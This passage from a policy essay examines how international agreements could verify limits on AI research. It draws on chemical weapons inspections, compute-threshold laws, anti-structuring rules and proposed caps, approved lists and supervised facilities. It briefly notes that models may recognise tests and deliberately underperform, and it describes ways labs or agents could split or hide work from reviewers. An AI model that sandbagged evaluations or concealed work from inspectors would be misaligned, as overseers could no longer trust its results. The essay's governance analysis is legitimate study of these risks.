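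The exemptions made purpose part of the rule again, but tied it to facts an official can check, such as whether a disclosure went to someone responsible for fixing the flaw or whether a system's owner gave permission. An agreement on AI could likewise exempt dangerous-capability tests whose results go to a regulator. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss might have qualified.

However, a program that exploits a flaw loses most of its value once the manufacturer has repaired the flaw, while a training method that a laboratory discovers during a safety test is just as useful after the regulator has read the report.

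### Purpose and quantity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines what it prohibits largely by purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them are chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

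This definition covers substances the drafters had never heard of. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not then on the treaty's lists. It still counted as a chemical weapon under the definition, and the member states agreed in 2019 to add such agents to the lists. An AI agreement that defined prohibited research by purpose would also cover methods invented later.

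But the treaty's routine inspections depend on lists and amounts. Thiodiglycol, for example, is useful in making inks and is also a precursor of mustard gas. States must declare plant sites that produce, process or consume more than one tonne of it a year, and sites that handle more than 10 tonnes are open to routine inspection. Inspectors check that the declared amounts are right and that nobody has diverted any of the chemical. In simplified form, they can calculate

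unexplained amount = opening stock + produced + bought − used − sold − closing stock.

If an ink factory starts the year with 5 tonnes of a chemical, buys 40, uses 30 and has 6 left, it has to account for the missing 9. The cause may be innocent, such as waste or a bad meter, but inspectors know to ask about it. A state may also never hold more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group of chemicals, even for permitted purposes.

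Research has no equally good quantity to balance, though chip-hours come closest. If a company declared fine-tuning for a single insurance product and used 50,000 chip-hours, an inspector could reasonably ask why. But the insurance job would take only about five chip-hours at full speed, less than the normal variation in any company's use. Scher considers an undeclared cluster the size of eight H100s effectively undetectable.

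A second difficulty is that knowledge isn't used up. If the factory diverts a tonne of thiodiglycol to a weapon, it has a tonne less for ink, but the insurance company can sell its claims model and keep the weighting rule without anything going missing from its accounts.

Some of the treaty's powers don't depend on amounts. Scher points out that inspectors may interview a facility's staff, and that a member state can request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Inspectors could interview staff at AI laboratories in the same way. The effectiveness of short-notice inspections is harder to judge because no state has ever requested one.

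### Adding up computation

AI laws already deal with one kind of splitting. A developer could train a model in several stages, each below a legal threshold, so the laws count the stages together:

*C* = *C*(original training) + *C*(reinforcement learning) + *C*(fine-tuning) + …

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If the original run takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations, reinforcement learning 1.5 × 10²⁵ and fine-tuning 10²⁵, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the model is covered even though no single stage exceeds the threshold.

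The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its cumulative training computation is above 10²⁵ operations. The Act's introductory text includes in that total the computation used to improve the model before its release, such as generating artificial training data. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the insurance company's base model had taken 5 × 10²³ operations to train, the fine-tuning would have to be more than 8,000 times larger to reach that threshold.

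Export law has used the same idea for chips. The Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau has now rescinded, included an exemption for small buyers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, in any number of shipments. Splitting an order therefore did not raise the limit.

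Each law has to specify which computation to add together. The chip exemption counted by buyer, while SB 53 and the AI Act count by model. Counting by model works for training, because the computation from each stage improves the same weights, but it works badly for research. If the insurance company trained 40 small models to study its weighting rule, each would have its own total, and the company might delete all of them and keep only the rule. If it then used the rule in a large model, none of the earlier computation would count toward that model's total.

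Adding up the compute for a whole project would not help much either. Forty jobs of this size would take only 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1 percent of the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a guide to which models are general-purpose. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great deal of ordinary product work.

### When splitting itself is an offense

US law prohibits some ways of splitting up cash transactions. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add together transactions that they know are by or for the same person on the same day. A customer might still spread deposits over several days or several banks, which is called structuring. Doing this to evade the report is an offense under section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, even if every deposit is small and the money is honestly earned.

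The offense depends on the person's purpose. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay a casino debt with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that a transaction over $10,000 would be reported, he went from bank to bank buying checks for smaller amounts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that prosecutors had to prove both that he meant to avoid the report and that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove knowledge of the law the same year.

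The broad offense also caught people who were not hiding another crime. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authorities had seized money for suspected structuring, and found that the money came from a legal source in 91 percent of them. A 2019 law limits such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime.

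Export law has a similar prohibition. Exporters may send some listed goods without a license if the order is below a certain value, but they may not split a larger order to qualify.

An agreement could make it an offense to divide a research project in order to avoid review. This would make violations much easier to prove, because inspectors would only have to show that the project had to be submitted for review and that someone divided it to escape that duty. They would not have to show how much the research had improved AI. The duty would still need a clear trigger, which is hard to define for research, though easy for cash. Requiring certain laboratories to file every project would avoid the need for a size threshold, but someone would have to define what counts as one project.

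The evidence would also be different. A series of deposits just under $10,000 is suspicious because few people have another reason to make them. But researchers can save money by running small, separate experiments, so the pattern of jobs would rarely prove that anyone had split a project to avoid review. Prosecutors would need more direct evidence, such as an instruction to an AI agent to keep related experiments under different accounts so that reviewers would not connect them.

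## How could an agreement depend less on declared purpose?

A ban on splitting research to avoid review still depends on why somebody split it. Negotiators could instead write rules about what inspectors can observe, such as which method a program uses or how much computation a company devotes to experiments. Such rules are easier to check, but they also stop some work that nobody meant to forbid.

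### Moving resources instead of banning research

The Institute for Progress, or IFP, proposes a way to slow risky research without banning it. The US government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A threshold might be a certain rate of improvement in AI models, or an AI system's discovery of an efficient attack on a widely used encryption method. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move chips and researchers to other work. The companies could run existing models for more customers, build new applications, or do research that makes AI safer and society more resilient. IFP does not think the evidence justifies doing this yet, but it wants the government to prepare.

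But product development and safety research are also the labels that would best disguise the risky research, and both categories would grow under any such plan. In an example from Dean and Larsen, research that makes AI more capable falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computation. Serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and other research, including safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent. A company that wanted to continue its old experiments could hide them among almost three times as much permitted research.

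IFP's plan for a contest touches on this problem. Teams would receive small clusters of chips and make mock agreements with one another about how to use them. They would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. One suggested agreement lets teams run finished models but not pretrain new ones, so a verifier has to identify the kind of computation. Another forbids running a particular model or a slight variation of it, so a verifier has to identify the weights. The hardest allows reinforcement learning only if its aim is to make a model better aligned, meaning more likely to pursue the goals its developers intend. A trusted AI auditor might approve the aim, but IFP says this rule "may be impossible to verify in principle".

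Negotiators would therefore do well to state their goals in terms of observable facts. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 2026) examines how goals for AI governance can become concrete claims that others can check. It discusses three approaches to checking claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Negotiators could, for instance, replace the goal "no research toward superintelligence" with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "every training run on this cluster in March used a method from the agreed list". But rewriting a goal this way usually changes what it covers. A laboratory could satisfy the claim about March and still make progress toward superintelligence with the methods on the list.

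### Four rules and what they would cost

| Rule | What the verifier must establish | Lawful work that would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use a listed technique, whatever the aim | Which method a program uses | Products and safety tests that need the technique |
| A company may spend only so much computation on experiments, under any label | How much computation went into experiments | Safety research and product trials, which must share the allowance |
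| Chips may run only approved models and jobs | Whether a job matches an entry on the list | Anything new, until someone approves it |
| Restricted methods may be used only in supervised facilities | Whether anyone used them elsewhere, and what left the facility | Projects that cannot get a place |

Under a technique ban, an inspector would not need to know why the insurance company ran its tests of general reasoning. If the weighting rule were on the list of banned techniques, finding it in the training program would be enough to show a violation. The company would lose any improvement the rule had made to its claims decisions. The ban could also stop important safety work. OpenAI relied mostly on reinforcement learning when it tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become, so a ban on that technique for large models would have ruled out the test as OpenAI ran it.

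Such a ban would be hard to word. A narrow description of the weighting rule would miss close variants, while a ban on every method that gives training examples different weights would cover techniques in ordinary textbooks.

A cap on experimental computation avoids the need to describe methods. Dean and Larsen propose limiting capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable, to 15 percent of a company's computation. Applying that limit requires someone to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition: restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially, the definition must still work when companies redescribe what they do, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it.

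Counting all work by AI companies would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can spend the rest of their computation on safety. But they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development. Relabeling an experiment as safety research would then not help a company, because the experiment would still count toward the cap. A company could still evade the cap by declaring a training run as service to customers, but sensors could often detect this.

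A cap on all research, regardless of its declared purpose, could greatly reduce safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example, all research uses 68 percent of computation before any cap. If a cap limited that to 15 percent and companies cut every kind of research in proportion, safety and other non-capabilities research would fall from 4 percent of computation to about 0.9 percent. Under Dean and Larsen's own plan, which exempts such research from the cap, its share would rise to 11 percent. Companies might protect their safety teams from the cuts, but a cap that applied equally to all research could not require them to.

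A cap also slows research without ruling out any particular line of it. A company with 100,000 H100s could still use 15,000 of them, enough for 1,875 eight-chip experiments at once. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that take little computation as negligible. That is reasonable for slowing overall progress but not for enforcing a ban, since many important inventions have needed very little computation. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think that is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

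Another option is to limit which models may do AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest allowing only older ones, perhaps nine months old. Inspectors can establish a model's age from a log that identifies its weights. But if newer models may still serve customers, inspectors must decide which sessions are research, which again depends on their purpose. Limiting every use of new models would avoid this problem, but would also keep them from customers. In a forum post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find computation caps about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

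With an approved list, inspectors don't have to recognize every forbidden activity, because anything not on the list is forbidden. Scher and colleagues would limit medium-sized training runs to approved methods. Scher also considers restricting chips to approved models, and leans toward listing permitted models rather than forbidden ones because it is hard to prove that a model can't do prohibited research. To get a model approved, a developer might remove some of its training data, train it to refuse prohibited research, or test whether it can do such research, but none of these methods is robust yet.

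Scher gives an example of stricter conditions. No more than 5 percent of a model's training data could be computer code, and the model would have to score below a limit on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check both without asking what anyone planned to do with the model. But programmers would probably get much weaker assistants, although most programmers have nothing to do with AI research.

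The list would also need constant upkeep. If it identified programs by their hashes, even fixing a typo would require a new approval. If it described broad types of program, a reviewer would have to judge whether each new program fit one. The insurance company could fine-tune its model in the usual way, but would have to wait for approval to try the weighting rule. A company that tries dozens of small changes a year would need very fast approvals.

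In supervised facilities, safety researchers could use methods that the agreement restricts elsewhere. To prevent evasion, Scher suggests having high-risk researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices, on computers that run monitoring software. Researchers could run a test like OpenAI's under the same arrangement. Supervisors would see the whole project instead of reconstructing it from scattered jobs, and they could make sure the dangerous version of the model was deleted at the end.

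Such places are expensive. IFP cites estimates by the research organization RAND for a data center that could run AI models while protecting their weights from capable state attackers. A small demonstration facility would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million. Universities and small laboratories would have to share facilities, and some useful projects would not get a place. IFP also notes that verification equipment can give attackers and disloyal staff new ways in, so users may have to accept less security or less checking than they would like. Supervisors would still have to judge which projects to admit, and researchers would leave with what they had learned.

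All four rules assume that inspectors know about the chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can get around almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on computing power that nobody effectively monitors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares three enforcement tasks: keeping states and companies from escaping an agreement's controls, stopping them from acquiring uncontrolled resources, and finding hidden capacity. Finding hidden capacity is the first to become infeasible as the computation needed for a violation shrinks.

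### Drawing the line at how much the AI does

Some proposals focus on how researchers work rather than what they want to achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* concerns AI systems that improve their own design, training or code, then use the improved version to make further improvements. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks how to distinguish this process from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

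A lineage graph could reveal part of such a loop. If agents running model A write the program that trains model B, and agents running B write the program that trains model C, the log could show this however the jobs were labeled. But AI companies already use each generation of models to help build the next, so the pattern alone would not distinguish routine work from something more dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology expects self-improvement to come through many small steps rather than one breakthrough, and says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

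Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), on a Chinese business news site, sets out a scheme with five levels:

| What the AI does | Proposed control |
|---|---|
| Helps with ordinary research and development | No extra limits |
| Optimizes automatically toward a fixed goal | Isolation from other systems, and logs |
| Forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on its resources, and mandatory outside tests |
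| Carries out most of the research process | A special license and continuous audits |
| Improves itself without depending on people | No unsupervised development; international assessment of every experiment |

The scheme would also bar any single system from controlling every stage of the loop and require people to approve all major changes. A log could show whether an agent or a person launched a job and whether the agent that proposed a change also graded the result, but not whether the person who approved the change had understood it.

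These levels address the loss of human oversight, which is only one reason to restrict research. If an engineer invented the weighting rule and an AI helped her write the code, the work would belong to the lowest level, even if the rule made general-purpose models far more capable. An agreement meant to stop such improvements would need another restriction.

### Testing for gains that the declared work does not explain

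Inspectors could also test the models that a company produces. If an agreement limits computation and research, models should improve slowly or not at all, so a sudden improvement suggests that the company's account of its work is incomplete. Scher thinks such tests would be most useful where inspectors can see little of the development process. However, inspectors could not test a model that a company kept secret.

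One way to express an unexplained gain is

*g* = *C*(known) / *C*(declared),

where *C*(declared) is the computation that the company says it used and *C*(known) is the amount that known methods would need for the same score. Suppose a company declares a training run of 2 × 10²³ operations, but the model scores as well as one trained by known methods with 6 × 10²³. Then *g* is 3, so the company apparently needed only a third of the expected computation.

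This kind of check helps against decomposition because inspectors don't have to find the separate experiments. If a laboratory made five improvements that each reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 1.3, and their effects multiplied, the final model would have a *g* of about 3.7, even though each improvement alone might not have attracted attention.

But a high *g* has many possible causes. The company may have used a prohibited method or more chips than it declared. It may also have found better data, trained on the outputs of a stronger model, or accidentally included the test questions in the training data. Some of these would break an agreement and others might not. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even METR, working inside Anthropic, attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI only "with substantial uncertainty".

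Another weakness is that forecasts may be unreliable. Scher says the field has no strong basis for predicting how a given amount of computation, data and research will affect a model's abilities. If forecasts were usually correct only to within a factor of two, a *g* of 3 would stand out, but a *g* of 1.5 would not. A method that saved a third of the computation could therefore go unnoticed until the laboratory combined it with others.

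A low score is also weak evidence of compliance. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and may then perform worse than they could. Testers can train a model further to bring out hidden abilities, but Scher says they can't yet establish an upper limit on what it can do. He concludes that test results can show a need for investigation but can't prove a violation.

Lifland and colleagues propose using such measurements in a way that avoids this problem. Regulators would measure what models can do and adjust how much computation companies may use for research. If models improved faster than planned, regulators would reduce the allowance, whatever the cause. They wouldn't have to establish who had broken a rule, but honest companies might lose computation because a competitor cheated.

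### From a flag to a finding

Suppose the insurance company's next model has a *g* of 3, and the lineage graph connects it to the five jobs that tested the weighting rule. An agreement could let inspectors proceed in four steps:

1. They ask the company to explain the gain and say what the related jobs were for. Many cases could end here, for example if the company had simply bought better data.
2. They request records. Scher suggests that high-risk organizations keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs for this purpose. Inspectors can compare these with the log and with the company's explanation.
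3. They interview the researchers and, if necessary, inspect the site. To guard against misconduct, Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview. A search could require a warrant from an international judge whose appointment the host country had accepted.
4. They make a finding. It might clear the company, establish that it kept inadequate records, or establish that it did prohibited research. A separate question is whether its government knew.

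How much evidence each step requires should depend on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the project is prohibited, *A* the harm of taking the step against an innocent party, and *L* the harm of failing to take it against a guilty one. Taking the step is worthwhile on average if

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *L*).

Asking a question does little harm. If missing a violation would be 49 times as bad as questioning an honest company, inspectors should ask whenever *p*, the probability of a violation, is above 2 percent. If a wrong public accusation would be four times as bad as waiting for more evidence, *p* should be above 80 percent before anyone makes one. These ratios are invented, and rival governments would disagree about the real ones.

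A wrongly accused company could lose customers, staff and months of work. A wrong accusation between rival states could do much more damage. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who fear a secret project may consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, so a mistaken finding could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Their draft would begin enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions, but states could then disrupt a dangerous project in other ways, so an error might also lead to a wider conflict.

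The early steps should therefore be confidential where possible. Lim and Kok (2026) describe a proposed channel for AI incidents in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two governments could use a similar channel to ask about a suspicious project before either took a public position. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for warning signs that both sides agree on and brakes they can enforce without trusting each other. If both governments had agreed beforehand that an unexplained *g* of 3 justified a question, the question would look less like a political attack.

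### Who has to prove what?

Under a technique ban, inspectors would have to prove that a program used a forbidden method. Under an approved list, the operator would have to show that its job matches an entry. This is convenient for inspectors, but it could be impossible for a company to disprove an accusation that it has a hidden purpose. The insurance company could document that it wanted better decisions on claims, but it could hardly prove that nobody there was interested in the reasoning score.

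A compromise would be to divide the burden between the operator and the inspectors. Once inspectors gave specific grounds for suspicion, the operator would have to explain the work and produce its records. The inspectors would still have to prove that the research was prohibited. If records were missing, they could find the operator guilty of failing to keep them, which is much easier to establish than prohibited research and less likely to cause an international crisis. The penalty for missing records would have to be substantial, or an operator doing prohibited research would accept it to avoid the larger penalty for the research itself.

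Scher also suggests that high-risk organizations regularly submit statements from perhaps five or more employees in different divisions, declaring that no prohibited research is active or planned. He thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Its main value might be giving each signatory a personal reason to ask colleagues what they were working on.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each have their own means of verification, and there might be no neutral court to make the final decision. Each country might therefore reach its own finding and then try to convince other governments. It would need evidence it could show them, which is a reason to prefer rules about methods and amounts over rules about intentions.

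### The dispute over broad bans

Some supporters of restrictions see the difficulty of verifying purpose as a reason to ban more. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. On this view, restricting a narrow group of researchers now would avoid the need to monitor almost everyone later.

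A broad ban might also work without catching every violation. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most companies, investors and researchers obey the law. He calls the figure speculative and notes that it depends on credible enforcement. The threat of prosecution would do less to deter a secret government program, since the state that runs it also decides whom to prosecute.

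Others think broad restrictions would give up too much. IFP warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. It says restrictions could delay or prevent benefits such as new medicines and faster economic growth, and it wants to avoid creating a regulator that a few companies or officials could misuse. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it from a worse position. He also criticizes many pacing proposals, but thinks policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one.

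The most difficult disagreement is over how an agreement would affect safety research. IFP wants to move resources into this research, partly because solving safety problems might allow automated research to continue. Scher and colleagues think relying on AI to solve them would be an irresponsible gamble, since early systems might be unable or unwilling to help. Neither position establishes how much safety work needs restricted methods. Supervised facilities could accommodate a few kinds of test under a fairly broad ban, but if most safety work needs those methods, the ban would stop much of the research that might eventually make it safe to lift.

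Another objection is that the agreement would restrict freedom of inquiry. In the United States, companies and researchers could challenge controls on research in court, and a 2025 paper from MIRI examines the risk of lawsuits under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials might also abuse the agreement's powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that followed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That comparison is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely soon. Independent oversight and narrow legal powers would reduce the danger of abuse whether or not it is.

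*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This argument is more plausible for limits on large training runs and identifiable methods than for rules about what researchers hope to learn.

Even the broad ban in the MIRI draft would leave the problem of purpose, because it exempts AI for particular applications. The insurance model would presumably qualify, so the company could still study its weighting rule. The negotiators could attach observable conditions to the exemption, such as allowing only approved base models, known training methods and data about the application. The company could then improve its decisions on claims, but it would need permission to try the weighting rule, even if it had no interest in general-purpose AI.
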